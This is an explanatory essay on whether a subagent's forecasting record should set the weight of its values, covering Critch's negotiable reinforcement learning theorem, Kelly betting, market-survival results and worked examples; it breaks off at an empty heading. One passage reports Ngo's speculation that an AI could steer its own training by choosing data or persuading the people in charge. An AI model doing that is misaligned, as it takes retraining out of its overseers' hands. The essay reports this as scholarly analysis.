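# Whether forecasting success should decide how much a value counts inside an agent

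## Agents made of parts that both predict and want

Multi-agent theories of mind describe a person or machine as a collection of parts that compete and cooperate over what the whole will do. In some of these theories, each part (or subagent) has both beliefs about the world and aims. A part that forecasts well gains influence over parts that forecast badly, and its aims gain influence too. Such an agent could come to care more about one thing and less about another without ever judging that the first deserves more care. Theorists disagree about whether that would be a fault, and it is unclear how many real minds behave this way.

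The best-known modern version of the idea comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky proposed to explain how intelligence could arise from things that have none by building a mind from "many little parts, each mindless by itself". The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as any part or process of the mind simple enough to understand on its own, and an agency as an assembly of such parts considered for what it accomplishes as a unit. Neither definition requires a part to believe or want anything, and an agent can be as simple as a subroutine.

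Minsky's larger agencies come closer to having aims, as in a story that Kaj Sotala (2019) quotes in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*. Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem, and then imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. Anger at Challenger kept him awake for a while, even though that kind of problem had never interested Challenger. Minsky explains that an agency for Work had used Anger to stop Sleep. An agency that could switch off sleep or hunger directly would soon wear the body out, so evolution must have removed the direct connections, and Work had to act through Anger instead.

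Later theorists give this kind of internal conflict as their main reason for describing one agent as several. Sotala uses it to explain akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. A person who knows that a new habit would be better may still keep the old one, because some subsystems favour the change and others remain unconvinced. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, goes further in *Coalitional agency* (2024) and treats an agent's goals as subagents that have some awareness of their situation, pursue their own interests and bargain with one another. Ngo grants that this is more plausible for a large subagent, such as a whole worldview, than for a small, low-level one.

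Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. In this theory, human values are influences on decisions, called "shards", that past rewards have strengthened and particular contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. This reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend.

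### Beliefs, aims and weight

A part has beliefs, as the term is used here, if it assigns probabilities to things that might be observed, and it has aims if it ranks outcomes as better or worse. A part can have one without the other. A chemist's protein-folding program makes predictions but has no aims, so it does not compete with the chemist for control of the laboratory. A craving might push towards chocolate but predict very little. Forecasting can shift an agent's values only where the same part has both beliefs and aims.

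Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives a formal account of such parts, although the paper is about separate parties: two nations that share an AI system, say, or a couple who buy a domestic robot. Each party has its own probabilities for how the world behaves and for what the machine will observe. Each also has its own utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history of the world. Before the machine has observed anything, a policy (a rule for choosing actions in the light of observations) that suits both parties maximises

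w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂]

Here E₁[U₁] is the utility that the first party expects by its own beliefs, E₂[U₂] is the same for the second party, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are nonnegative numbers that add up to one. Critch also suggests that a single person might be acting, roughly and without knowing it, on a mixture of several such outlooks. A shift of weight towards one of them might then feel to that person like finding the answer to a moral question.

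More recently, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, also start by separating prediction from wanting. They define each part by a probability distribution over outcomes and a welfare function over the same outcomes. To form the beliefs of the whole, they raise each part's probability for an outcome to the power of that part's weight, multiply the results and rescale. For most of their theorems, though, they set a part's welfare equal to the logarithm of its own probabilities, so each part favours what it expects. A preference for cats, for example, becomes a high probability of petting one. This suits language models, which are trained to give high probability to the text they see, but a part that forecasts well and wants the wrong things becomes hard to describe. Lee and colleagues also fix the weights in advance,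 so a part's forecasting record does not change how much it counts.

*Weight* is how much a part's aims count when the whole agent chooses. If the wish to rest has three times the weight of the wish to work, the agent rests unless working would bring more than three times as much utility. *Wealth* is an internal currency that parts gain or lose by betting, bidding or being paid. A part that pays three tokens to choose dinner, and earns five when dinner goes well, has two more tokens to bid with tomorrow. In market models, a part's wealth determines its weight, but other models have weights without any currency.

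A part's *forecasting record* is how much probability it gave in advance to what then happened. If it rains one morning, a part that gave rain a 90% chance has a better record for that day than one that gave it 30%. *Bayesian updating* turns these records into degrees of trust by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the observation, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one. For example, if two equally trusted hypotheses give a coin an 80% and a 40% chance of landing heads, their weights after a single head are two thirds and one third. Under a staking rule called Kelly betting, parts that bet against one another gain and lose wealth in the same way, so a rule for revising beliefs can become a rule for distributing power.

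*Endorsement* is an agent's approval of a value on reflection, as opposed to merely being moved by it. Sotala gives the example of checking social media when bored. The habit is interesting enough to keep reinforcing itself, so it has weight, but it lacks endorsement because Sotala thinks, on reflection, that the older habit of letting the mind wander was worth more.

Last, a policy is *Pareto optimal* if it can't be improved for one party, by that party's own beliefs and aims, without making it worse for another. If one part of an agent would like to spend Saturday afternoon in the garden and the other part does not care how the afternoon goes, a plan that leaves the afternoon empty is not Pareto optimal. The standard is weak. Critch points out that a policy can meet it by serving one party and ignoring the other.

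### Thrift and kindness

An agent might have two parts, thrift and kindness, each with a weight of one half. Thrift wants to save money, and kindness wants to give it to people who need it. They agree about what things cost, who is in need and what a gift would do. They disagree only about the chance of rain before noon, which has nothing to do with the worth of saving or giving. Thrift puts the chance at 60% every day, and kindness puts it at 50%. The true chance is 60% each day, regardless of the weather on other days.

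If the two parts had disagreed about whether gifts help the people who receive them, kindness's mistakes would have been about something central to kindness, and it might be reasonable to give it less weight because of them. A mistake about rain is a weaker reason to do so, and this one is small. Still, if weight follows the forecasting record, an agent that began evenly torn over a spare ten pounds will lean further and further towards saving it, only because kindness predicts rain less accurately.

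### The worry as an argument

Many people's first reaction is that something has gone wrong here. Critch notes the usual complaint, that mixing "is" and "ought" in this way is a "type error", like adding a distance to a temperature. Spelled out, the worry has three premises:

1. A part's weight rises with its forecasting record.
2. That record does not show whether the part's aims deserve weight.
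3. A value's weight should answer only to what bears on whether it deserves weight.

It follows that the agent's values are shifting in response to something they should not respond to.

The argument is valid only if premise 2 means that a good record is no evidence at all about a part's aims. Even weak evidence would justify some shift in weight, though perhaps not the shift that the rule produces. The strong reading looks safe in the rain example. It looks less safe when a part forecasts the very things it cares about, a case covered in the section on whether accuracy is evidence of a value's worth. Premise 3 is vulnerable at the word "only", because parties can have reasons to shift weight that have nothing to do with desert, most obviously a bargain they all accepted in advance. This is the objection made in the argument that weight should follow forecasts.

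Premise 1 does not hold everywhere. It is true of parts that stake their influence on their forecasts, as the arithmetic of betting in the next section shows. For internal markets, it depends on what the markets reward their parts for. For the drives that shard theory describes, it depends on whether a drive has its own beliefs to bet on. Each case has its own section. An agent's designer could also try to make premise 1 false, as some of Ngo's proposals would. The sections on keeping forecasting apart from valuing and on the stability of values discuss how that might work and what the drawbacks would be.

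### Does it, should it, and can the agent stop it

Whether a value's weight actually depends on forecasting success is a factual question about a particular mind or design. It is easily confused with whether the weight should depend on forecasting success, or whether an agent that disapproves could prevent it. Evidence on one question often has no bearing on the others.

On the factual question, the evidence people cite most readily about brains comes from experiments on rats. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food less appealing, by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness, and test whether the rats still press when no food arrives. After moderate training they press much less, but after long training on a simple task they keep pressing as before. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal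 and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain this with two controllers. One works out the consequences of each action step by step, so it adjusts at once when the food loses its value. The other stores a single number for each action, which is quick to use but becomes outdated. They propose that the brain relies on whichever controller's estimate of an action's value is less uncertain, and their simulations reproduced the pattern seen in the rats.

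Control in this model follows expected accuracy, but both controllers estimate the chance that an action will lead to a reward worth having. Because they share that aim, the model does not show weight moving between values. Sotala goes further and suggests that the brain may track which subsystems, among those with different goals, predict best in a given situation and give their bids extra weight. The rat evidence does not support this suggestion. In Sotala's own model, accuracy would also be only one of several influences on a subsystem's weight. Another is the importance of its concern, so immediate survival outranks creative exploration whatever their forecasting records.

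Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, conclude that for a policy to be Pareto optimal, the weight on each party's utility must change over time according to how well that party's prior beliefs fit what the machine observes. If the parties start from the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed. Critch told Filan (2020), in an interview about the paper, that the result is not normative, and added, "I don't think that's how you should do things". Critch worries that people would agree to the arrangement because their own mistaken beliefs made it look good, and would then lose control of the machine one small bet after another. Critch would rather have the parties share information, so that their beliefs improve while their preferences stay as they are, but claimed no strong view on what the right rule is.

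An agent that objects to such a rule may still be unable to escape it. Ngo raises the objection that training may simply update a neural network, without giving its goals any chance to bargain over their own future. Ngo replies that in the long run an AI could influence its own training, for instance by choosing the data, steering what it explores and how it thinks, or persuading the people in charge. Ngo also suggests that an unsophisticated part might keep a large share of influence because it locked that share in before the other parts became cleverer. In the example, kindness would then keep its half however badly it forecast the rain. Ngo says that all of this is speculative.

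People have some control over their internal weights, but it is mostly indirect. Sotala knew that the phone habit was bad, but the compulsion grew anyway. The remedy Sotala describes starts with several weeks of practice at just noticing the urge. A slower, goal-directed system can then bid for a different response to boredom, and must keep doing so until the new response has been rewarded often enough to win without those bids.

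## How betting turns a forecasting record into influence

Suppose that thrift and kindness each hold half of an agent's internal wealth, and that a part's wealth determines its weight. Every morning, each part bets on the weather by dividing all its wealth between a pot for rain and a pot for a dry day. In the evening, the parts that put money in the correct pot split the contents of both pots in proportion to what they put there. Weight therefore moves to the part that bet a larger share of its wealth on the correct outcome.

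### Staking wealth and sharing the pot

Suppose the parts' total wealth is one, and m is the share of it bet on rain. If it rains, each unit bet on rain pays 1/m, so m acts as the price of a bet on rain. A part with wealth w that bets a fraction a of it on rain and the rest on no rain ends up with w · a / m if it rains and w · (1 − a) / (1 − m) if it doesn't.

A part could choose a so as to make its expected wealth as large as possible. It would then put everything on whichever outcome looked cheap, and lose the lot the first time it was wrong. Kelly betting maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead. For a part that gives rain the probability q, the expected logarithm is

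q · log a + (1 − q) · log(1 − a) + terms that do not contain a

and this is largest when a = q. A part that thinks rain 60% likely puts 60% of its wealth on rain, whatever the price. The reason for using the logarithm is that repeated bets multiply wealth, so changes in its logarithm add up from day to day, and a higher average change means faster growth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, cite the standard result: over enough bets, a Kelly bettor almost surely ends up richer than an otherwise identical bettor who follows another rule.

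When every part bets this way, the rain pot holds the sum of each part's wealth times its probability of rain:

m = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

The price is therefore the average forecast, weighted by wealth. On the first morning it is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 55%. Setting a equal to q in the payout gives the rule for the evening:

new wealth = old wealth × probability given to what happened ÷ price of what happened

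This is Bayes' rule, with a part's wealth in place of the trust placed in a hypothesis. Dividing by the price is the rule's rescaling step.

### Two bettors and a coin

Two people have 100 dollars each. One thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and the other thinks 10%. A bookmaker offers even odds on both sides. The first person bets 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails, and the second bets 10 on heads and 90 on tails. The coin lands heads and winning stakes double, so the first person now has 120 dollars and the second has 20. The bookmaker keeps the other 60.

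If they had bet against each other instead, the heads pot would have held 70 of their 200 dollars, making the price of heads 35%. They would have finished with about 171 and 29 dollars. The ratio is six to one either way, because the price scales both payouts equally and leaves the ratio of their forecasts, 60% to 10%, unchanged.

A group of Kelly bettors bets as a single Bayesian would who was unsure which of them to believe. Suppose a third person has 200 dollars and no opinion about the coin, but thinks the other two are equally likely to be right. This person gives heads a 35% chance, bets accordingly with the bookmaker, and ends up with 140 dollars, the same as the other two combined. After seeing one head, the third person trusts the first bettor over the second by six to one, and so gives another head a chance of 37/70, or about 53%. If the two bettors divide their 120 and 20 dollars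 as before, they put 74 of their combined 140 dollars on heads, which is the same fraction.

The first bettor might want the money for a hospital and the second for fireworks, or the other way round, and they would still finish with 120 and 20 dollars. The update uses each bettor's wealth and probability and the price, but not their utility function.

### Thrift and kindness, day by day

Each wet day multiplies thrift's wealth, relative to kindness's, by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Each dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A dry day costs thrift more than a wet day earns, but wet days are more common. Using natural logarithms, the average daily change in the log of the odds is

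0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201

This number, 0.0201, is the relative entropy of kindness's forecast, which measures how far the forecast is from the true probabilities. Thrift's relative entropy is zero because its forecast is exactly right. In a typical run, where exactly 60% of days are wet, the odds in thrift's favour grow by an average factor of e^0.0201 per day.

| Days of betting | Typical odds, thrift to kindness | Thrift's share of wealth | Agent's forecast of rain | Chance that thrift is behind |
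|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 55% | – |
| 100 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% | 58.8% | about 18% |
| 300 | 420 to 1 | 99.8% | 60.0% | about 4% |

After 100 typical days, the agent gives its spare ten pounds away only if the gift is worth more than 7.5 times as much to kindness as saving the money is to thrift. After 300 days, the gift has to be worth 420 times as much. By then, betting has improved the agent's forecast of rain by five percentage points, but for most purposes the agent has stopped being kind.

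If the parts had started with each other's aims but kept their own forecasts, the agent would have become just as lopsided in favor of generosity. If both had put rain at 50%, neither would have gained from the other, however bad that forecast was, because bets move wealth only where the parts' forecasts differ. Critch's theorem, the subject of the next section, has the same feature.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the agent's improved forecasts can be than those of any participant in its market. They score each forecast by its log loss, the logarithm of one over the probability given to what happened. The market's total loss never exceeds a participant's by more than log(1/w), where w is that participant's starting share of the wealth. For thrift, which started with half, the limit is log 2, or about 0.69, however many days pass and whatever the weather, even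 if an adversary chooses it. The limit holds because the logarithm of a participant's share grows by exactly the market's total loss minus the participant's own, and the share can't exceed 1.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth. Each bettor had a fixed belief about the probability of an event, drawn at random between 0 and 1. They bet 150 times on the event, whose true probability was one half, and the price closely followed the frequency with which it had occurred so far. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. At that point, bettors whose belief was near two thirds had the most wealth, and wealth was distributed across beliefs as Bayes' rule prescribes. The price improved because wealth moved from inaccurate bettors to accurate ones, even though no bettor learned anything.

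Their model assumes that bettors ignore their own effect on the price. This is harmless in a large crowd but doubtful for two parts that each own half the market. If thrift noticed that its own money was pushing up the price of rain, it would expect to do better by putting slightly less than 60% of that money on rain. The exact match with Bayes' rule therefore holds only if the parts bet their beliefs without considering their effect on the price, or a designer makes them do so.

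### A case with no values to carry along

For some purposes, weighting by accuracy is clearly right. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) uses wagers to combine the answers of several language models. Each model gives a probability for every possible answer to a question, along with a wager. The combined forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by their wagers. Once the answer is known, each model receives its wager multiplied by its lead in accuracy over the other models, minus a charge that grows with the square of the wager. Because of the charge, a model's best wager is proportional to its expected lead, or zero if that lead is negative.

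The researchers used four small open models with seven to nine billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. They left the models unchanged and trained a small extra network for each one. This network sets the wager based on the model's internal state after the model has processed a question.

In one experiment, copies of a single medical model, Aloe, answered questions about biomedical research. For each question, one randomly chosen copy received the abstract of the relevant paper. A copy answered 87.6% of questions correctly with the abstract and 63.1% without it. A plain average of the copies' forecasts was right 71.7% of the time with four copies but only 67.2% with eight, because the additional uninformed copies diluted the informed copy's forecast. Averages weighted by wagers scored 87.0% and 87.1%, respectively. The betting networks had learned to bet heavily when their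 copy had the abstract and almost nothing when it did not.

In another experiment, all four models answered questions without any extra information. On medical exam questions, the best single model scored 79.8%, a plain average 76.5% and the wager-weighted average 81.2%. A centralised method with access to every model's internal states scored 82.7%. On a broad test of general knowledge, the wager-weighted average scored 86.8%, about level with the best single model at 87.2%. Aloe made the largest average wagers on the medical questions, and the general-purpose model Gemma 2 made the largest on general knowledge.

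These wagers are set afresh for each question, so a model's success on one subject does not let it dominate another. Luo and colleagues also analyse a simpler variant in which truthful participants stake everything they have won so far. Under suitable assumptions, their budgets then follow Bayes' rule, as thrift's and kindness's do. Even this variant would raise no worry about values when the question is what a medical trial found, because that question has an answer, participants gain influence only over the forecast, and their aims do not decide how the forecast is used. By contrast, when thrift wins bets on the weather, it gains influence over decisions about money.

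### Patience as the taste that survives

So far the parts have reinvested all their wealth, but a part might also have to spend some of it to influence what the agent does. If the part that values kindness has to spend internal currency on every gift the agent makes, it has less to bet on tomorrow's weather. A part's aims can then affect its survival after all.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study markets where traders save, spend and bet. They show that if markets are complete, meaning traders can bet on every possible outcome, only beliefs and discount factors determine who survives in the long run. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A trader with a discount factor of 0.97 per day values a benefit tomorrow at 97% of the same benefit today.

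The reasoning is easiest to see in a simple case that Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, work through. The chances are the same in every period and do not depend on what happened before, and the traders never change their beliefs. The total supply of goods stays between two fixed positive limits. Every trader gives some probability to everything that can happen. Each trader's utility always rises with consumption, but by less and less, and the benefit of a little more consumption grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. Under these conditions each trader has a survival index:

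survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy of the trader's beliefs

Any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes, meaning that the trader's consumption shrinks towards zero. Even a trader with the highest index does not always survive.

Traders' attitudes to risk don't affect the long-run outcome. In an efficient market, the ratio between two traders' marginal utilities (the benefit each would get from a little more consumption) depends on how patient they are and how well their beliefs have fitted events. If one trader has the lower index, the ratio of that trader's marginal utility to the other's grows without limit. Since the total supply is bounded, this can happen only if the trader's marginal utility goes to infinity, which means their consumption goes to zero. The exact shape of the utility function affects only how consumption falls along the way.

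For example, kindness might have a daily discount factor of 0.99 and thrift one of 0.97. Thrift can discount its own internal currency more steeply than kindness does, even though it favours saving the agent's money.

| Part | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift | −0.0305 | 0 | −0.0305 |
| Kindness | −0.0101 | 0.0201 | −0.0302 |

The logarithms of the discount factors differ by about 0.0204, slightly more than the 0.0201 that kindness loses by forecasting badly. So kindness drives out thrift, even though thrift's forecasts are perfect. The price of rain settles at kindness's forecast of 50%, which makes the agent's forecasts permanently wrong. Blume and Easley note that a trader's patience can compensate for mistaken beliefs, and market prices then come to reflect those beliefs.

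The margin in this example is so small that it would take more than 1,400 years of daily bets for kindness's expected gain to equal the usual variation from luck, so the two parts are evenly matched in practice. If the discount factors were further apart, the patient part would win much sooner.

All the traders in this model consume the same good, so the tastes it compares don't include a preference for giving over saving. The mechanism still suggests which aims would do badly in an internal market where parts of an agent pay to get their way. A part that wants to relieve suffering today has to spend its winnings today, while a part that wants to leave something to posterity can let them build up. Even if both forecast equally well, the second would tend to crowd out the first over time, and it is hard to see why this should count in its favour.

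Attitudes to risk affect which traders survive unless traders also choose how much to save. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, review earlier work by Blume and Easley in which all traders save at the same rate. In that setting, traders with accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility, who are in effect Kelly bettors, drive out everyone else, and a trader with correct beliefs but the wrong attitude to risk can disappear. The pots for rain and dry weather fit this setting because both parts save everything. If thrift maximized expected wealth rather than the expected logarithm of wealth, it would bet everything on rain at a price of 55% and have a 40% chance of being ruined by the first evening. So utility plays no part in the update if all the parts follow the Kelly rule, but if they choose their own stakes, the market also selects for a particular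 attitude to risk.

### Disagreements that no bet can settle

Complete markets are a strong assumption, since they require a bet for every distinction that matters. If the parts also disagree about whether a wet day will bring drizzle or a storm, but the only pots are for wet and dry, a part can be badly wrong about storms forever without losing influence for it.

In the abstract of the same 2006 paper, Blume and Easley report that in incomplete markets a trader's utility function can affect whether the trader survives, and that accurate traders need not win. Coury and Sciubba prove a more general version of this result. When there are fewer kinds of bet than possible outcomes, several different sets of beliefs can lead a trader to make the same trades. If a trader with one of these sets survives, so would a trader with any of the others, including some that are far from the truth. Coury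 and Sciubba also construct an economy with two traders, one with correct beliefs and one who is mistaken and more impatient. The mistaken trader survives anyway, and prices would be different if this trader learned the truth.

A mind would need a very large number of bets to let its parts bet on everything. With fewer bets, influence depends less closely on forecasting record than it does in the calculation with two pots. Kindness can then make some errors without losing influence, but a part that is wrong about important things can also keep its influence, and tastes other than patience can affect which parts win.

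### Parts that learn

In the rain example, the forecasts attached to thrift and kindness never change. Real forecasters usually revise theirs, and how fast they learn affects how much wealth they keep. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of learner in a market where bets are available on every outcome. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible probabilities and updates its trust in each. A no-regret learner doesn't need such a list. Its regret is the total amount by which the logarithm of its wealth falls short of what the best fixed division of wealth among the bets, chosen with hindsight, would have produced. It adjusts its stakes so that its average regret shrinks towards zero.

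If two traders start with equal wealth, the log of the ratio between their wealth equals the difference between their regrets. A trader therefore survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. A learner whose regret grows only logarithmically with time is close to perfect by the usual standards of machine learning, yet a Bayesian who considers a finite list of probabilities that includes the true one will drive it out of the market.

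The Bayesian loses this advantage, though, if the true probability is missing from its list. It then settles on the nearest probability on the list, its losses grow steadily forever, and any no-regret learner will eventually take all its wealth. Random errors in how heavily the Bayesian weighs new evidence have the same effect, even if they are tiny and average out to zero.

A small forecasting error takes a long time to wipe out a part's influence. A part that put rain at 59% would fall behind thrift at about 0.0002 a day, roughly a hundredth of kindness's rate, because an error one tenth the size produces about one hundredth of the loss. In a simulation by Easley and colleagues, the true probability was 70%, and the closest figure available to the Bayesian was 80%. It competed against a no-regret learner whose options included 70%. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half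 the wealth about half of the time. In the second half of a million-round run, it held almost none.

Bayesian updating also adapts slowly when the world changes. Suppose that after 3,000 days of betting, the true chance of rain falls to 50%. Kindness is now the better forecaster, but thrift leads by odds of more than 10²⁶ to 1. Kindness would typically need almost another 3,000 days to catch up, and for most of that time the agent would keep trusting the wrong forecast.

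Easley and colleagues address this with a small change to the update. After applying Bayes' rule on day t, the learner adds 1/t² to the weight of every hypothesis, regardless of its record, then rescales so that the weights sum to one. Early on, the weights of bad hypotheses still collapse quickly, but later the addition keeps them from falling much below 1/t². If the world never changes, regret stays bounded by a constant with high probability, and if it changes a few times, regret grows only with the logarithm of time. Applied to the two parts, the rule would keep kindness's weight on day 3,000 at around one part in nine million or more, and kindness could then typically catch up in less than 800 days. Easley and colleagues justify the addition purely by better forecasts, so even an agent that cares only about accuracy has a reason not to let its losing parts lose nearly all their weight.

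### Wealth from luck

The last column of the first table gives the chance that thrift is behind despite being the better forecaster. After 100 days this is about 18%, because 55 or fewer wet days are enough to put kindness ahead, which is not rare when the average is 60. Thrift's expected lead takes about 97 days to equal the standard deviation of that lead. Against a part that forecasts 59%, it would take about 26 years. Over shorter periods, differences in wealth are weak evidence of which part forecasts better.

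Bold forecasts also gain more from luck. A third part might put the chance of rain at 70%, which is further from the true chance, measured by relative entropy, than kindness's 50%. If eight of the first ten days are wet, which happens about 12% of the time, this part nearly doubles its wealth relative to thrift's. Given enough time, it would lose those gains.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) describes a market in which traders bet on a public signal, such as whether a newspaper column will be optimistic. The true probability of optimism is the average of all living people's estimates of it. Everyone receives the same income and learns from the same events by the same rule, which gives more weight to recent events. Occasionally someone dies and is replaced by a newcomer with a random opinion. No trader has better information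 than any other, but those whose opinions happen to fit the next few signals become rich, and the price moves towards their beliefs.

Bouchaud and Farmer simulated a million people over 300 years, with a life expectancy of 50 years. The probability implied by the market price was usually within 1% of the true one, but was sometimes off by more than 15%. Wealth became very unequal, with a long tail of extremely rich people, although nobody had any lasting skill. Bouchaud and Farmer trace the result mainly to people dying and being replaced. If the same people lived forever and weighted all their experience equally, they would all come to believe the true probability.

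Whether an internal market would behave like this depends on how long its parts last and how quickly their surroundings change. If thrift and kindness bet on the rain in the same climate for decades, their wealth would closely reflect their forecasting skill. But if the agent acquired new parts every few weeks, or moved to a new climate each season, control of the spare ten pounds would often go to whichever part had recently been lucky in its bets.

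## The argument that weight should follow forecasts

Critch proves that weight must follow forecasts if an agent's parts disagree about the facts and its policy is Pareto optimal for them, even if the parts never place a bet. An agent with fixed weights may therefore be passing up a policy that all its parts would have preferred at the start. This is the best argument for letting forecasting success decide how much a value counts, partly because it relies only on what the parts want and doesn't assume that good forecasters have better values.

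### What Critch proves

Critch's two parties choose a policy for their shared machine before it has observed anything, and each knows what the other believes. Critch shows that if the policy is Pareto optimal, there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that the machine always takes the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂]

P₁(observations) is the probability the first party assigned in advance to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility the first party would now expect after updating its own beliefs on those observations. The machine judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what happened. The ratio of thrift's weight to kindness's changes each day exactly as it did when they were betting.

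The first of the proof's two steps is geometric. Each policy is a point on a graph, with the first party's expected utility on one axis and the second party's on the other. The machine can toss a coin at the outset to choose between two policies, so every point on the line between them is also available. The available points therefore form a convex shape. A straight line can be drawn through any point on the shape's upper right edge so that the whole shape lies on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights for which the policy at that point maximises w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂]. Conversely, any policy that maximises such a sum with two positive weights is Pareto optimal, because a policy that was better for one party and no worse for the other would have a larger sum.

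The second step restates the two parties' problem as the problem of a single agent facing a hidden coin that lands heads with probability w₁. If the coin landed heads, the world works as the first party believes, and outcomes are scored by the first party's utility function. If it landed tails, the second party's beliefs and utility function apply instead. A policy's expected utility in this problem equals the weighted sum from the first step, so a Pareto optimal policy is the best policy for this agent. The agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability it assigns to heads after those observations is proportional to w₁ · P₁(observations), which is the weight in the formula.

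If the parties share the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel out. The weights then stay fixed, and the machine maximises the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. The economist John Harsanyi proved this theorem in 1955. His argument supports fixed weights only where everyone agrees about the probabilities, though people often take them to be the neutral way to combine several sets of values.

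### A bet on the colour of a cake

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the theorem with Alice and Bob, who share a robot that will soon have to divide a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

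One possible policy is to give the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this, and so does Bob.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total utility that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cut the cake in half | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Red to Alice, green to Bob | 27 | 27 | 30 |
| Toss a fair coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Always give it to Bob | 0 | 30 | 30 |

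No fixed weighting can match the bet. Suppose Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, whatever the colour. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and halving it scores 20. If r is below one third, Bob always gets the whole cake and Alice expects nothing. If r is between one third and two thirds, the robot always halves the cake and each expects 20. If r is above two thirds, Alice always gets the whole cake. At exactly one third, giving Bob the whole cake ties with halving it, and the robot could choose between them by colour. Alice would still never get more than half, so she can't expect more than 20. The same is true of Bob at two thirds.

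If the weights start equal and then follow the forecasts, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 90% and lowers Bob's to 10%. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, so Alice gets it all. A green cake goes to Bob by the same calculation.

The robot would stop doing this and halve the cake if the value of each half, h, were more than 27, because halving scores h. Alice and Bob would also stop wanting the bet at that point, since each expects 27 from it. A rule that shifted the weights less would get some cases wrong. If a red cake raised Alice's weight only to 80%, the robot would switch at 24, and if h were 25, it would halve the cake even though both preferred the bet.

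The colour of the cake matters to the robot only because Alice and Bob disagree about it. Critch and Russell compare this to two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Whoever holds the money then needs to know the year, even if nobody has any other use for that information. Rain matters in the same way when thrift and kindness disagree about how likely it is. Suppose they must decide in advance how to use £10 tomorrow, and each cares only about how much money goes to its own purpose. They could save £5 and give £5 whatever the weather. Or they could save £9.50 and give 50p if it rains, and give the whole £10 if it stays dry. Thrift, who puts the chance of rain at 60%, then expects £5.70 in savings, and kindness, who puts it at 50%, expects £5.25 in gifts, so both prefer this plan to the even split.

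### The rule at work on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. The agent walks across a simulated frozen lake, a grid of squares with two goals. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and is certain that every step lands where intended. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one step in five slips onto a neighbouring square.

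In one run the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful steps it turned towards goal 1. The party that wanted goal 1 had given those eight successes a probability of 1. The other party had given them 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the ratio of their weights had shifted by a factor of about six in favour of the party that wanted goal 1. In another run the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on the first step. The party that wanted goal 1 had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. If it had allowed a 1% chance of a slip, its odds would have fallen by a factor of 20 instead.

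The researchers also estimated the losing party's expectations at each point by simulating 100 runs from there under that party's own beliefs. In the run on firm ice, the party that wanted goal 2 stayed hopeful until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. A party in that position has a motive to break the agreement, a problem covered in the section on the stability of values. The researchers computed the agent's policy from the theorem, so its behaviour isn't evidence that the policy is good. It does show that an agent can change its goal abruptly when weights cross a threshold, and that the forecasts that decide the weights need have little to do with the goals.

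### Whose interest the bets serve

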